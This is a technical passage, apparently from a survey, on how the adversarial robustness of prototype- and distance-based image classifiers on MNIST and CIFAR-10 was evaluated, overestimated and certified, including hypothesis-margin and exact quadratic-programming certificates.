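Accuracy measured under attack can overestimate exact robust accuracy by orders of magnitude. A figure of 32.32% means that about 3,232 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images withstand attack, but only 28 withstood AutoAttack, a factor of 115 fewer. The original figure is therefore useless as an estimate. The original evaluations of the three defences also went wrong in different ways.

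### Fixed centres

Pang and colleagues choose one centre $\mu_c$ per class before training begins. All the centres lie at distance 10 from the origin of feature space, spread so that the smallest angle between any two is as large as possible. Three centres form an equilateral triangle, four form a regular tetrahedron, and ten form the equivalent shape in nine dimensions. The centres, which they call Max-Mahalanobis centres, never move. Training adjusts only the network that turns an image x into a feature vector z(x), by minimizing

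$$L(x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|z(x) - \mu_y\|_2^2$$

The model predicts the class with the nearest centre, so in feature space it is a nearest prototype classifier with one prototype per class. A softmax turns the distances into probabilities at test time but is not used in training. Pang and colleagues argue that ordinary cross-entropy training lets the features of a class spread thinly, because the loss depends only on differences between logits. They expected tightly packed features to make robustness easier to learn.

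The packing also makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish. With ten classes, the squared distance between any two centres is 2 × 10² × 10/9 ≈ 222. A well-trained feature lies close to its own centre, so its squared distance is near 0 for the right class and near 222 for each of the others. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found this pattern in the defence's logits, the largest of which was near 0 and the rest near −200. With a gap of 222, the softmax gives each wrong class a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁶, which rounds to zero in single precision, so the gradient becomes zero too. This explains why APGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 89.48%, four points below the accuracy without an attack.

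Squaring makes the problem depend heavily on scale. If the centres kept the same arrangement but were at distance 5 instead of 10, the gap would shrink from 222 to 56, and the wrong-class probabilities would be around 10⁻²⁴, large enough not to round to zero. Changing the attack's loss also removes the problem. When Croce and Hein ran plain PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss, accuracy was below 2% at every step size they tried, whereas with cross-entropy it was about 86%.

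Pang and colleagues knew that cross-entropy suited their network poorly, and they designed adaptive attacks for it. Their untargeted PGD attack maximizes the distance from the correct centre, and their targeted one minimizes the distance to a chosen wrong centre. With 50 steps, the untargeted attack reduced the accuracy of their 110-layer network to 31.4%, and the targeted attack reduced it to 34.4%.

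The untargeted version can reach a high loss without causing any mistakes, because moving a feature away from the right centre need not bring it closer to a wrong one. Suppose an attack pushes a feature from $\mu_y$ straight outwards to $2\mu_y$. Its distance from the right centre rises from 0 to 10, so the loss rises from 0 to 50. But its distance from every wrong centre also rises, from 14.9 to 23.3. The right centre is still the nearest, so the label does not change.

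Pang and colleagues also tried SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from the outputs at random nearby points. On a 32-layer network, accuracy under SPSA fell from 57% to 37% as they raised the number of points per estimate from 128 to 8,192. PGD reduced accuracy to 36% in the same number of steps, and they took the agreement as evidence against gradient masking. However, both attacks maximized the same flawed loss. Their similar results show that they maximized it about equally well, but provide little evidence about whether adversarial examples exist.

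### The attack by Tramèr and colleagues

Tramèr and colleagues first tried dividing the logits by a large constant, a trick that had broken an earlier defence with similarly extreme logits. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 24% to 18%. They then dropped the softmax and cross-entropy altogether and minimized

$$\|z(x) - \mu_t\|_2^2$$

for each wrong class t in turn. This left less than 0.5% accuracy at ε = 0.031.

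A likely reason why rescaling helped so little is that untargeted cross-entropy pushes a feature towards all the wrong classes at once. For a feature at its own centre, the nine wrong centres are equally far away, so the push towards each is equally strong. The combined push is towards the origin, where the feature reaches the decision boundary after travelling a distance of 10. If it moved straight towards a single wrong centre, it would reach the boundary halfway there, after 7.5. These distances are only a rough guide, because an attacker controls pixels and cannot move features freely, but they suggest that choosing a target works better.

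The two papers disagree about what the original evaluation did. Tramèr and colleagues write that it included no adaptive attacks and maximized cross-entropy. Pang and colleagues describe their adaptive losses in detail, and the results support their account: cross-entropy PGD leaves accuracy at about 86% on this network, so it could hardly have produced a figure of 31.4%. Their targeted loss is the same, up to a factor of one half, as the one that later broke the defence. The main visible difference is that Tramèr and colleagues repeated the attack for all nine wrong classes, whereas Pang and colleagues describe it with a single target label. Trying all nine targets may reduce the share of images on which the attack fails from a third to almost zero.

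The adversarially trained version kept much more of its robust accuracy, which fell from a reported 55.0% to 43.48%. Most of that robustness probably comes from the adversarial training. In the original tests, a network that Pang and colleagues trained on adversarial examples with ordinary cross-entropy scored 53.9%, only 1.1 points less than the one with fixed centres. Under AutoAttack, the larger network of Mądry and colleagues, which has no fixed centres, scores 44.0%. Croce and Hein did not test a matching cross-entropy network, so the centres may still help a little. The cross-entropy attack still performed badly on the adversarially trained version, leaving its accuracy at 57.07%, while Square Attack, which has no access to gradients, reduced it to 49.73%.

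### Learned centres

Mustafa and colleagues give each class a learned prototype $w_c$ in feature space. For a feature vector f of class y, with k classes in all, their prototype conformity loss is

$$L_{PC} = \|f - w_y\|_2 - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq y}\Big(\|f - w_j\|_2 + \|w_y - w_j\|_2\Big)$$

The first term pulls the feature towards its own prototype. The terms in the sum push the feature away from the other prototypes and the prototypes away from one another. Training starts with cross-entropy alone and then adds the new loss at three depths of the network. In their CIFAR-10 tests, accuracy under PGD was 13.6% with the loss at the last layer only and 27.2% with it at all three depths.

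The paper gives a nearest-prototype rule for prediction, but the experiments use an ordinary softmax layer, which Mustafa and colleagues found to perform equally well. Distance therefore affects the features learned during training but does not determine the predicted label. Proving that an input lies far from a boundary between prototypes would not show how far it lies from the softmax layer's boundaries.

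Croce and Hein list the reported accuracy as 32.32%. In the main CIFAR-10 results, at the slightly smaller ε of 0.03, accuracy under PGD ranges from 27.2% without adversarial training to 46.7% with it. The PGD attack takes 10 steps of size ε/10. The steps add up to exactly ε, so an attack that starts from the original image can move a pixel to its limit only if the gradient for that pixel keeps the same sign at every step.

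Here the attack's step size mattered more than its loss. With 100 steps and five restarts, cross-entropy PGD reduced accuracy to 17.0% at step size ε/10 and to 4.4% at step size 2ε. The Carlini–Wagner loss gave similar results, 18.3% and 4.4%. Croce and Hein suggest that when such large steps work best, the defence has probably made the loss surface unsuitable for ordinary gradient methods, and PGD works more like an informed random search.

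Mustafa and colleagues checked for gradient masking, and their network passed. Multi-step attacks beat one-step attacks, white-box attacks beat black-box ones, and accuracy fell to zero as ε grew. They also ran an adaptive attack on the combined training loss, which lowered accuracy under PGD only from 27.2% to 27.1%. These checks can expose some faulty evaluations, but a weak attack can produce all the expected trends and still miss nearly every adversarial example within ε.

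### Radial basis units

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues insert units between the layers of a network that respond to a feature vector f according to its distance from a learned centre $c_k$:

$$\phi_k(f) = \exp\!\big(-\beta_k\,(f - c_k)^{T}\,\Psi^{-1}(f - c_k)\big)$$

The matrix Ψ stretches and rotates the space before distance is measured, so some directions count more than others. The network learns Ψ, the centres and the widths $\beta_k$ jointly with its other parameters. It appends weighted sums of these responses to the ordinary features and passes both on, and a softmax on the final combination gives the label. The output depends less strictly on distance than in an RBF network, because the ordinary features still reach it directly and an attacker's change can affect it through them.

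The argument for the defence is that an exponential is nearly flat far from its centre, so a small change to the input barely alters the response. If D is the squared distance in the exponent and β = 1, the slope with respect to D has size 0.37 at D = 1 but only about 10⁻¹¹ at D = 25. This does reduce sensitivity, but only locally. A larger move can bring the feature close to a centre, where the response changes quickly, and the tiny slope at the starting point makes that move hard for a gradient attack to find.

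The reported accuracy of 64.25% comes from a ten-step attack with momentum. A 40-step PGD attack used only ε = 0.1. To check the result without relying on exact gradients, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues ran SPSA at ε = 0.3, which left 70.9% accuracy, and they concluded that masked gradients did not explain the robustness. Square Attack, which is also black-box, later left 0.00%, so one failed black-box attack is no better evidence of robustness than one failed gradient attack.

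Croce and Hein had to retrain this network from the released code, so they did not attack the original. Plain PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss reduced accuracy to 0.00% at all three step sizes. With cross-entropy, accuracy stopped falling at about 20%, a difference due to the loss alone.

### Which scores to give AutoAttack

AutoAttack needs one score per class, and a distance-based classifier can supply probabilities, negative distances or negative squared distances. All of these rank the classes in the same order when the probabilities come from a softmax over the distances, so they give the same labels. They can give very different attack results. Voráček and Hein use the negative distance to the closest prototype of each class:

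$$s_c(x) = -\min_{w \in W_c} d(x, w)$$

where $W_c$ is the set of prototypes with label c.

The earlier example with two prototypes shows why probabilities are a poor choice. The input (1, 3) has squared distance 10 from the right-class prototype at (0, 0) and 18 from the wrong-class one at (4, 0). A softmax over the negative squared distances gives the wrong class a small but usable probability of 0.0003. If we measure the same points in units one tenth the size, the squared distances become 1,000 and 1,800, and the wrong class's probability, about e⁻⁸⁰⁰, rounds to zero along with the cross-entropy gradient. In either unit, the difference between the two squared distances has a gradient pointing straight at the boundary.

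The DLR loss doesn't help once the scores have saturated. If the classifier outputs probabilities of 1 for the right class and 0 for all the others, the untargeted DLR loss is (0 − 1)/(1 − 0) = −1 throughout the surrounding region, so there is no gradient to follow. Multiplying the scores by a positive constant doesn't change the loss, but the loss can't recover differences lost to rounding. Anyone testing such a model should therefore pass AutoAttack the scores from before the softmax.

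Negative distances also have a weakness, because each score depends only on the closest prototype of its class. The gradient therefore ignores the other prototypes, even if one of them would lead to a misclassification with a smaller perturbation. With an ℓ∞ distance, the gradient usually involves only the pixel that differs most from the prototype. Attacking negative distances still worked well for the ℓ∞ prototypes that Voráček and Hein trained on MNIST. At ε = 0.3, accuracy under AutoAttack was 78.86% and their certified accuracy was 78.68%, so the attack missed at most 18 vulnerable images out of 10,000.

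## Learned prototypes certified by the hypothesis margin

For a nearest prototype classifier that compares raw pixels, two distances give a lower bound on the adversarial radius. The first, d₊, is the distance from the input to the nearest prototype of the correct class, and the second, d₋, is the distance to the nearest prototype of any wrong class. If d₊ < d₋, the classifier is correct, and no change to the input smaller than (d₋ − d₊)/2 can alter the label. This bound is called the hypothesis margin. It was introduced in 2002, and GLVQ, the standard method for training the prototypes, in 1995, both before the term "adversarial example" came into use.

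### How GLVQ places its prototypes

GLVQ derives from Kohonen's learning vector quantization (LVQ), which processes training examples one at a time. LVQ pulls a nearby prototype towards the example if they share a label and pushes it away otherwise. One version, LVQ2.1, moves a right-class and a wrong-class prototype at once, each by the same fraction of its distance from the example. The wrong-class prototype is usually farther away, so the push is longer than the pull. In the long run, the prototypes drift away from the data and the error rate rises again.

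The remedy came from Sato and Yamada, in *Generalized Learning Vector Quantization*, who derived the moves from a loss. For a training example x it is

$$\mu(x) = \frac{d_+^2 - d_-^2}{d_+^2 + d_-^2}$$

This lies between −1 and 1 and is negative exactly when the classifier labels x correctly. GLVQ minimizes the sum of μ, or of some increasing function of μ, over the training set. A step of gradient descent on μ, with a small step size α, gives

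$$w_+ \leftarrow w_+ + \alpha\,\frac{d_-^2}{(d_+^2+d_-^2)^2}\,(x - w_+), \qquad w_- \leftarrow w_- - \alpha\,\frac{d_+^2}{(d_+^2+d_-^2)^2}\,(x - w_-)$$

Under GLVQ, the pull is d₋/d₊ times as long as the push. In the running example, the right-class prototype is at (0, 0), the wrong-class one is at (4, 0) and the input is at (1, 3), so μ is (10 − 18)/(10 + 18) = −0.29. The pull is 1.34 times as long as the push, compared with 0.75 times under LVQ2.1. On printed Chinese characters in 500 classes, GLVQ had an error rate of 0.05%, against 0.11% for LVQ2.1.

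Dividing by the sum makes the loss depend on the relative difference between the distances, whereas the certificate depends on the absolute difference. With plain distances, which GLVQ can use in place of squared ones, d₊ = 3 and d₋ = 4 give μ = −0.14, and d₊ = 1 and d₋ = 2 give μ = −0.33, but the hypothesis margin is 0.5 in both cases. Training can therefore lower the loss without increasing the margin. Saralajew and colleagues (2020) also tried a loss without the division, max(0, d₊ − d₋ + 2ε), which reaches zero once the hypothesis margin reaches ε. On MNIST with ℓ∞ distances, the ordinary GLVQ loss still gave higher certified accuracy at almost every ε, so the mismatch seems to do little harm in practice.

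### From moving prototypes to moving inputs

Crammer, Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues introduced the hypothesis margin in *Margin Analysis of the LVQ Algorithm* to explain why prototypes classify new data well. They compared it with another measure of how secure a decision is, the sample margin, which is how far an input can move before it meets the decision boundary. For a correctly classified input, the sample margin is the adversarial radius. The hypothesis margin is how far the prototypes can move, each in its own direction, before the input's predicted label changes.

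Crammer and colleagues chose the hypothesis margin because the sample margin is hard to compute and can change dramatically when the prototypes move slightly. They used it to show that, with high probability, the error rate on new data is at most the share of training examples whose margin is below a chosen θ, plus a term that grows with the number of prototypes and shrinks as θ or the training set grows. This bound does not consider adversarial attacks. But they also stated that the hypothesis margin never exceeds the sample margin, which makes it a certified lower bound on robustness.

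The inequality holds because moving the input by δ changes its distances to the prototypes exactly as moving every prototype by −δ would. An attack of size r on the input is therefore equivalent to moving all the prototypes by r in the same direction, so it cannot change the label if no way of moving each prototype by r does.

Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks*, suggested the margin as the reason why GLVQ withstood their attacks, but they had no proof of a certificate. The 2020 paper supplied one. A direct version needs only the triangle inequality. Suppose the classifier labels x correctly and ‖δ‖ < (d₋ − d₊)/2. Adding δ takes the input at most ‖δ‖ farther from its nearest right-class prototype w₊, and at most ‖δ‖ closer to any wrong-class prototype w. Hence

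$$d(x+\delta, w_+) \;\le\; d_+ + \|\delta\| \;<\; \frac{d_+ + d_-}{2} \;<\; d_- - \|\delta\| \;\le\; d(x+\delta, w)$$

The prototype w₊ is still closer than every wrong-class prototype, so the label does not change.

In the running example the hypothesis margin is (√18 − √10)/2 = 0.54, and the true radius is 1.0. The margin is smaller because it measures how far both prototypes would have to move to produce a tie. Moving the right-class prototype 0.54 directly away from the input, and the wrong-class one 0.54 directly towards it, makes both distances 3.70. At the input, the direction away from (0, 0) and the direction towards (4, 0) are 117° apart, so a step straight along one partly undoes the other. An attacker who can move only the input therefore cannot get the full effect of both moves with one step of 0.54.

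The margin has to be computed from unsquared distances, even if GLVQ trained with squared ones, because the proof relies on the triangle inequality, which squared distances don't satisfy. Here, half the difference of the squared distances would be (18 − 10)/2 = 4, four times the true radius.

### What "tight" means

Saralajew and colleagues call the hypothesis margin a tight lower bound, meaning that it equals the distance to the decision boundary for some inputs. Their proof uses an input that coincides with a prototype. If the input is at (0, 0), its distances to the prototypes are 0 and 4, so the margin is 2, and the boundary is also 2 away.

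This does not mean that the bound is close for a typical input. Every point with first coordinate 1 has a true radius of 1 in the running example, but the margin shrinks as the input moves away from the line through the two prototypes:

| Input | d₊ | d₋ | Hypothesis margin | True radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| (1, 3) | 3.16 | 4.24 | 0.54 | 1 |
| (1, 10) | 10.05 | 10.44 | 0.20 | 1 |
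| (1, 30) | 30.02 | 30.15 | 0.07 | 1 |

An MNIST image has 784 dimensions, but only one direction runs along the line between two given prototypes. The image can differ from both prototypes in all the other directions, which increases its distance to both without bringing it closer to the boundary. Euclidean certificates on images are therefore likely to be loose.

Khan and colleagues describe the hypothesis margin in one place as the distance to the decision boundary, and in another as half that distance. Neither description matches the margin in the running example, where the distance is 1.0 and half of it is 0.5.

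The bound is exact more easily for the ℓ∞ distance, which depends only on the coordinate with the largest difference. For an input at (1, 2), the ℓ∞ distance is 2 to the right-class prototype at (0, 0) and 3 to the wrong-class prototype at (4, 0), so the margin is 0.5. The attacker can raise the second coordinate by 0.5, which moves the input away from the right-class prototype, and raise the first by 0.5, which moves it towards the wrong-class one. Both changes can be made in full because the ℓ∞ limit applies to each coordinate separately. The input is then at (1.5, 2.5), which is 2.5 from both prototypes, so the bound is exact. With Euclidean distance, the same input has a margin of 0.68 and a true radius of 1. In images with hundreds of pixels, the pixel that determines the distance to the right-class prototype often differs from the one that determines the distance to the wrong-class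 prototype, so this kind of attack should frequently be available.

### Seminorms and other threat models

The 2020 theorem covers any distance that comes from a seminorm, which obeys the rules of a norm except that it can be zero for a non-zero change δ. For example, ‖Qδ‖₂ is a seminorm for any matrix Q, and if Q deletes some of the input values, changes to those values have size zero. Voráček and Hein later showed that the triangle inequality alone is enough for the certificate, so the inputs need not be vectors.

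However, the certified radius is in the classifier's own distance. Generalized matrix LVQ (GMLVQ) learns Q along with the prototypes. If Q stretches one direction tenfold, a certified radius of 1 in the learned distance allows a pixel change of only 0.1 in that direction. In the 2019 experiments on MNIST, Saralajew and colleagues ran six ℓ2 attacks and kept the most damaging result for each image. At perturbation size 1.5, accuracy fell from 93% to 3% for GMLVQ with 49 prototypes per class, and from 95% to 68% for GLVQ with 128 per class. Both methods enlarge a hypothesis margin, but GMLVQ enlarges it in the learned distance, where a small pixel change can be large.

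For the standard norms there is a general conversion, which follows from Hölder's inequality. Let m be the hypothesis margin under an ℓp distance, and let n be the number of input values. Any δ that changes the label satisfies

$$\|\delta\|_q \ge m \;\;\text{if } q \le p, \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_q \ge n^{\frac{1}{q}-\frac{1}{p}}\, m \;\;\text{if } q > p$$

On MNIST, an ℓ2 margin is converted to an ℓ∞ margin by dividing it by √784 = 28. A Euclidean margin must therefore reach 2.8 to certify an image at ε = 0.1 in ℓ∞, and 8.4 to certify it at 0.3. Saralajew and colleagues applied this conversion to their Euclidean GLVQ model. At 0.1, accuracy under attack was 81.55%, but the converted certificate covered only 2.85% of the images. At 0.3 it covered none. The gap was much smaller on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where accuracy under attack was 35.55% and the certificate covered 25.54% of the images.

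An ℓ∞ margin certifies an ℓ2 radius of the same size, but the resulting guarantee is weak. A margin of 0.3 certifies an ℓ2 radius of 0.3, while the customary ℓ2 perturbation size is 1.58. To get a useful guarantee from the hypothesis margin, one should usually train with the distance used to measure the attacker's budget.

### The 2020 experiments

Saralajew and colleagues trained separate GLVQ models with ℓ∞ and Euclidean distances. They attacked the ℓ∞ models with projected gradient descent (PGD), run for 200 iterations from three random starts, and the Euclidean models with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that causes a mistake. They reported error percentages, and the table also gives the corresponding accuracies.

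| Data set and threat model | Clean error | Error under attack | Certified error bound | Attacked accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.3 | 3.66 | 16.39 | 20.58 | 83.61 | 79.42 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 59.35 | 79.54 | 79.62 | 20.46 | 20.38 |
| MNIST, ℓ2, 1.58 | 4.19 | 32.42 | 65.61 | 67.58 | 34.39 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 36/255 | 51.41 | 58.40 | 61.90 | 41.60 | 38.10 |

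The ℓ∞ bounds are close, differing on CIFAR-10 by eight images out of 10,000. They therefore measure the model's robustness precisely, but the model is a poor classifier that mislabels 59% of the images even without an attack. The 2020 paper cites the small ℓ∞ gaps as evidence that the bound is tight in practice as well as in theory.

The Euclidean MNIST model contradicts that as a general claim. Its bounds are 33 points apart, and nearly the whole gap came from the looseness of the certified bound, since Voráček and Hein later computed the model's exact robust accuracy as 67.1%. The main paper reports only the certified error of 65.61% and leaves the attacked figure to the supplement, so a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model is fragile. A much smaller model, with two Euclidean prototypes per class, has the same problem. The 2024 paper by Saralajew and colleagues reports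 that at ε = 1 its accuracy is 59.6% under AutoAttack and its certified accuracy is 32.3%.

### RSLVQ: accurate prototypes without protection

The 2020 paper also includes a classifier with prototypes that did very badly under attack. Robust soft learning vector quantization, or RSLVQ, treats each prototype as the centre of a Gaussian bump and gives class c the probability

$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{w \in W_c} \exp\!\left(-d(x,w)^2\right)}{\sum_{w \in W} \exp\!\left(-d(x,w)^2\right)}$$

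where d is Euclidean distance, W is the set of all prototypes and W_c the set of those with label c. Training minimizes cross-entropy, as in an ordinary neural network. On MNIST, RSLVQ had a clean error of only 1.70%, less than half of GLVQ's. Under PGD at ε = 0.3 its error was 100%. ("Robust" in the name evidently doesn't refer to this kind of robustness.)

Saralajew and colleagues blame the softmax and the cross-entropy loss. They argue that the GLVQ loss rewards a larger difference between d₋ and d₊, and therefore a larger certificate, but they could give no such guarantee for RSLVQ. For example, with one prototype per class and squared distances of 95 to the right prototype and 105 to the wrong one, the cross-entropy loss is about 0.00005, so training barely moves the prototypes further, although the hypothesis margin is only 0.25. The GLVQ loss for the same distances is −0.05, far from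 its minimum of −1, so training continues to separate them.

The headline comparison exaggerates the effect of the loss. RSLVQ uses Euclidean distance, while the GLVQ model beside it in the ℓ∞ results uses ℓ∞ distance. The Euclidean GLVQ model also does badly at ε = 0.3 in ℓ∞, with an error of 89.47%. The supplement allows a fairer comparison between Euclidean GLVQ and RSLVQ. At ε = 0.1 in ℓ∞, the error under attack is 18.45% for Euclidean GLVQ and 93.97% for RSLVQ. At ε = 1.58 in ℓ2, the errors are 32.42% and 84.26%. The gap is still large, but these experiments cannot separate the effect of the training loss from that of RSLVQ's decision rule, which adds up the responses of many prototypes instead of using the closest one.

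A guarantee was lacking in 2020, but in 2024 Saralajew and colleagues proved a positive lower bound on the robustness of classifiers built from Gaussian responses. The bound's main term is the logarithm of the ratio between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes.

### Rejecting suspect inputs

The hypothesis margin can be computed without knowing the correct label, so a classifier in use can compute it for every input. Suppose an attacker changes an image by at most ε and this changes the label the classifier assigns. The original image is then within ε of the altered one and has a different label, so the altered image's margin cannot exceed ε. A system that rejects every input with a margin of ε or less will therefore catch every successful attack of size up to ε. Sato and Yamada had proposed a similar rule for ambiguous characters, with a threshold on μ,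 but without this guarantee.

The drawback is that the system also rejects some unaltered inputs. For the ℓ∞ model on MNIST, Saralajew and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.3 rejects about 20% of the unaltered test images and a threshold of 0.1 rejects about 6%. These rates are close to the certified error bounds at the same ε (20.58% and 6.67%) because the two counts differ only in the images that the model mislabels with a large margin. Some rejections are useful, since the model had mislabelled three of the first ten images that the 0.1 threshold rejected.

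A reviewer pointed out, in comments published with the paper by the machine learning conference NeurIPS, that this kind of certificate can identify only inputs that are guaranteed not to be adversarial. A small margin is not evidence of an attack, since thousands of clean images also fall below the threshold. The guarantee covers only changes up to ε, so an attacker who makes a larger change can produce an image that passes.

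### Against the neural network certificates of the time

For ℓ∞, the 2020 paper compares GLVQ with three ways of obtaining guarantees for neural networks. The convex outer polytope of Wong and colleagues encloses everything the network could output for the allowed changes in a simpler shape and checks that shape. ReLU stability training produces networks whose units seldom switch on or off within the allowed set, which speeds up exact verification. Interval bound propagation carries a lower and an upper limit for every value through the network, layer by layer. These are the percentages, with ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

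| Method | MNIST, clean error | MNIST, certified error bound | CIFAR-10, clean error | CIFAR-10, certified error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ | 3.66 | 20.58 | 59.35 | 79.62 |
| Convex outer polytope | 14.87 | 43.10 | 71.33 | 78.22 |
| ReLU stability | 2.67 | 19.32 | 59.55 | 79.73 |
| Interval bound propagation | 1.66 | 8.05 | 50.51 | 67.96 |

Saralajew and colleagues concluded that their guarantees surpassed those of other certification methods for networks. Their guarantees are much better than the polytope method's on MNIST at a radius of 0.3, but not on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST at 0.1, where the polytope method's certified error is 3.67% and GLVQ's is 6.67%. In ℓ2 on MNIST, the polytope method's certified error is 55.47% and GLVQ's is 65.61%, though GTLVQ, a relative of GLVQ whose prototypes are flat subspaces, roughly matches the polytope method at 55.32%. Their claim does not cover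 interval bound propagation, which they counted as a verification method because its figures came from an exact verifier. Two of the NeurIPS reviewers disputed that classification, and one wrote that the experiments did not support the claim.

The case for GLVQ is much stronger on speed. Classifying an input already requires the distances to all the prototypes, so the certificate adds only one arithmetic operation. The polytope method needed the equivalent of at least 749 runs of the network per MNIST image and 3,073 per CIFAR-10 image. Randomized smoothing, which the paper includes in its ℓ2 comparison, classifies many noisy copies of an image and gives a guarantee that holds only with high probability. It took 15 seconds for one CIFAR-10 image, and GLVQ certified the whole test set in that time. GLVQ's certificate is fast enough to compute the certified error after every round of training.

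Reviewers also doubted that images were the right test for prototypes. In the supplement, Saralajew and colleagues compared GLVQ with robust versions of boosted decision trees and stumps on three tabular data sets with 8 to 10 features each. On breast cancer records at ε = 0.3, GLVQ's certified error was 7.3% and the best tree model's was 6.6%. On diabetes records GLVQ was 1.3 points behind the best model, and on RNA sequences it tied for first at 21.4%. On images, the networks' lead soon grew. In 2022, Voráček and Hein listed two network methods with certified accuracies of about 93% on MNIST at ε = 0.3, compared with the 79.4% certified for GLVQ using the hypothesis margin.

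## The same prototypes certified exactly

Saralajew and colleagues trained a Euclidean GLVQ model on MNIST in 2020. At ε = 1.58, the hypothesis margin certifies 34.4% of the test images, but Voráček and Hein computed an exact robust accuracy of 67.1% for the same model. About 3,270 of the 10,000 test images are therefore robust but have hypothesis margins too small to prove it.

An exact answer is possible because, under Euclidean distance, the points equally far from two prototypes form a flat surface (a hyperplane), and the distance from a point to a hyperplane has a simple formula. The hypothesis margin relies only on the triangle inequality, so it doesn't use the flatness of the boundary.

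### The distance to a flat boundary

Take an input x at distance d₊ from a right-class prototype w₊ and at a larger distance d₋ from a wrong-class prototype w₋. A change δ causes a mistake when x + δ is at least as close to w₋ as to w₊:

$$\|x+\delta-w_-\|^2 \;\le\; \|x+\delta-w_+\|^2$$

Both sides contain ‖δ‖² when expanded, so it cancels and leaves a condition that is linear in δ:

$$2\,\delta\cdot(w_- - w_+) \;\ge\; d_-^2 - d_+^2$$

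The product δ · (w₋ − w₊) is at most ‖δ‖ ‖w₋ − w₊‖, and it reaches this value when δ points in the direction from w₊ to w₋. The smallest change that reaches the boundary therefore has size

$$\rho = \frac{d_-^2 - d_+^2}{2\,\|w_+ - w_-\|}$$

Dividing the hypothesis margin by this distance shows how loose the margin is:

$$\frac{(d_- - d_+)/2}{\rho} = \frac{\|w_+ - w_-\|}{d_+ + d_-}$$

By the triangle inequality, this ratio is at most 1, and it equals 1 only when the input lies on the segment between the two prototypes. In the running example, with prototypes at (0, 0) and (4, 0) and the input at (1, 3), ρ = (18 − 10)/(2 × 4) = 1.0. The ratio is 4/(3.16 + 4.24), or 0.54, which matches the hypothesis margin found earlier.

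The hypothesis margin can be loose even for an input in line with both prototypes. Voráček and Hein give an example with the input at 0, the right-class prototype at 1 and the wrong-class one at 2. The boundary is at 1.5, but the hypothesis margin is only 0.5 (their appendix prints it as 1). The right-class prototype lies between the input and the boundary, so an attacker has to move the input past that prototype to reach the boundary.

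### From two prototypes to thousands

When the right class has several prototypes, crossing one boundary may not change the label. Suppose we add a second right-class prototype at (4, 4) to the running example. The attacker's old target, (2, 3), is 2.24 from the new prototype and 3.61 from the wrong-class one, so the classifier still labels it correctly. To be at least as close to the wrong-class prototype as to either right-class one, the altered input needs a first coordinate of at least 2 and a second coordinate of at most 2. The nearest such point is (2, 2), so the adversarial radius rises from 1 to 1.41.

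In general, an attacker who aims for a wrong-class prototype v has to cross the hyperplane between v and every right-class prototype u. The distance to the farthest of these hyperplanes is therefore a lower bound on the change needed to reach v. The attacker can choose v, so the bound on the radius is the smallest of these values:

$$r(x) \;\ge\; \min_{v}\,\max_{u}\; \frac{\|x-v\|^2-\|x-u\|^2}{2\,\|u-v\|}$$

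In the example with three prototypes, both hyperplanes are at distance 1, so the bound is 1, but the true radius is 1.41. The bound is exact when the nearest point on the deciding hyperplane is on the wrong side of all the others. This is easy to check, and the check alone settled 32.6% of the correctly classified images for an MNIST model that Voráček and Hein trained. For the 2020 GLVQ model on CIFAR-10, it settled 73.0%.

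The remaining images need an optimization method from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*. For each wrong-class prototype v, they solve

$$\min_{\delta}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|\delta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x+\delta-v\|^2 \le \|x+\delta-u\|^2 \;\text{ for every right-class } u$$

The ‖δ‖² terms cancel, so each constraint is linear and the problem is a convex quadratic program, solvable in polynomial time. The shortest δ over all v gives the exact radius.

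Any δ that meets the constraints is a successful attack, so its length is an upper bound on the radius. The dual problem assigns a non-negative weight to each constraint. Any choice of weights gives a lower bound on the length of δ, and the best choice gives the exact minimum. Putting all the weight on a single constraint gives the distance to one hyperplane, which is how Wang and colleagues derived the min-max bound above. Their solver starts with all weights at zero and repeatedly adjusts the one expected to improve the bound most. This is fast because few weights end up above zero. In a test on 100 MNIST problems with about 7,600 constraints each, an average of 50 weights did. The nearest adversarial point was typically a corner where about 50 hyperplanes meet.

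The algorithm can skip most of the quadratic programs. Once it has found one adversarial change, it can discard every wrong-class prototype whose lower bound is larger than the size of that change. Voráček and Hein's MNIST model has 4,000 prototypes, of which 3,600 belong to wrong classes for any given image. After this pruning, an average of 1.77 quadratic programs per image remained, and exact certification took 0.49 seconds per image.

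A faster version of the min-max bound considers only the nearest right-class prototype. It takes about as many operations as the hypothesis margin and is never smaller, so there is little reason to use the margin for certification with Euclidean distance.

### What pixel limits add

Saralajew et al. and Wang et al. computed their bounds as if the attacker could move an input anywhere. But pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so the nearest point on a hyperplane may not be a valid image.

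Suppose an image has two black pixels, so x = (0, 0), the right-class prototype is (0.4, 0.4) and the wrong-class prototype is (0, 0.8). The nearest boundary point is (−0.2, 0.2), at distance 0.28, but a pixel cannot be darker than black. The nearest valid boundary point is (0, 0.4), so the true radius is 0.4. MNIST images are mostly black, so this limit often rules out part of an attacker's most efficient change.

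Voráček and Hein included the pixel limits in both the lower bounds and the exact calculation. For their 4,000-prototype model, the mean values over the MNIST test set were:

| Method | Mean ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis margin | 0.39 |
| Min-max hyperplane bound | 1.86 |
| The same, with pixel limits | 1.96 |
| Exact radius, with pixel limits | 1.99 |

Using the flat boundary accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Pixel limits account for most of the rest, and the quadratic programs add only 0.03 on average. The lower bounds with pixel limits took 33 seconds to compute for the whole test set, about a hundredth of the time for the exact radii. A small average difference can still matter at a particular ε if many images have a radius close to it. At ε = 1.58, a faster, cruder calculation certified 67% of the images in under two seconds, compared with the exact figure of 73.0%.

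### Attackers who use a different norm

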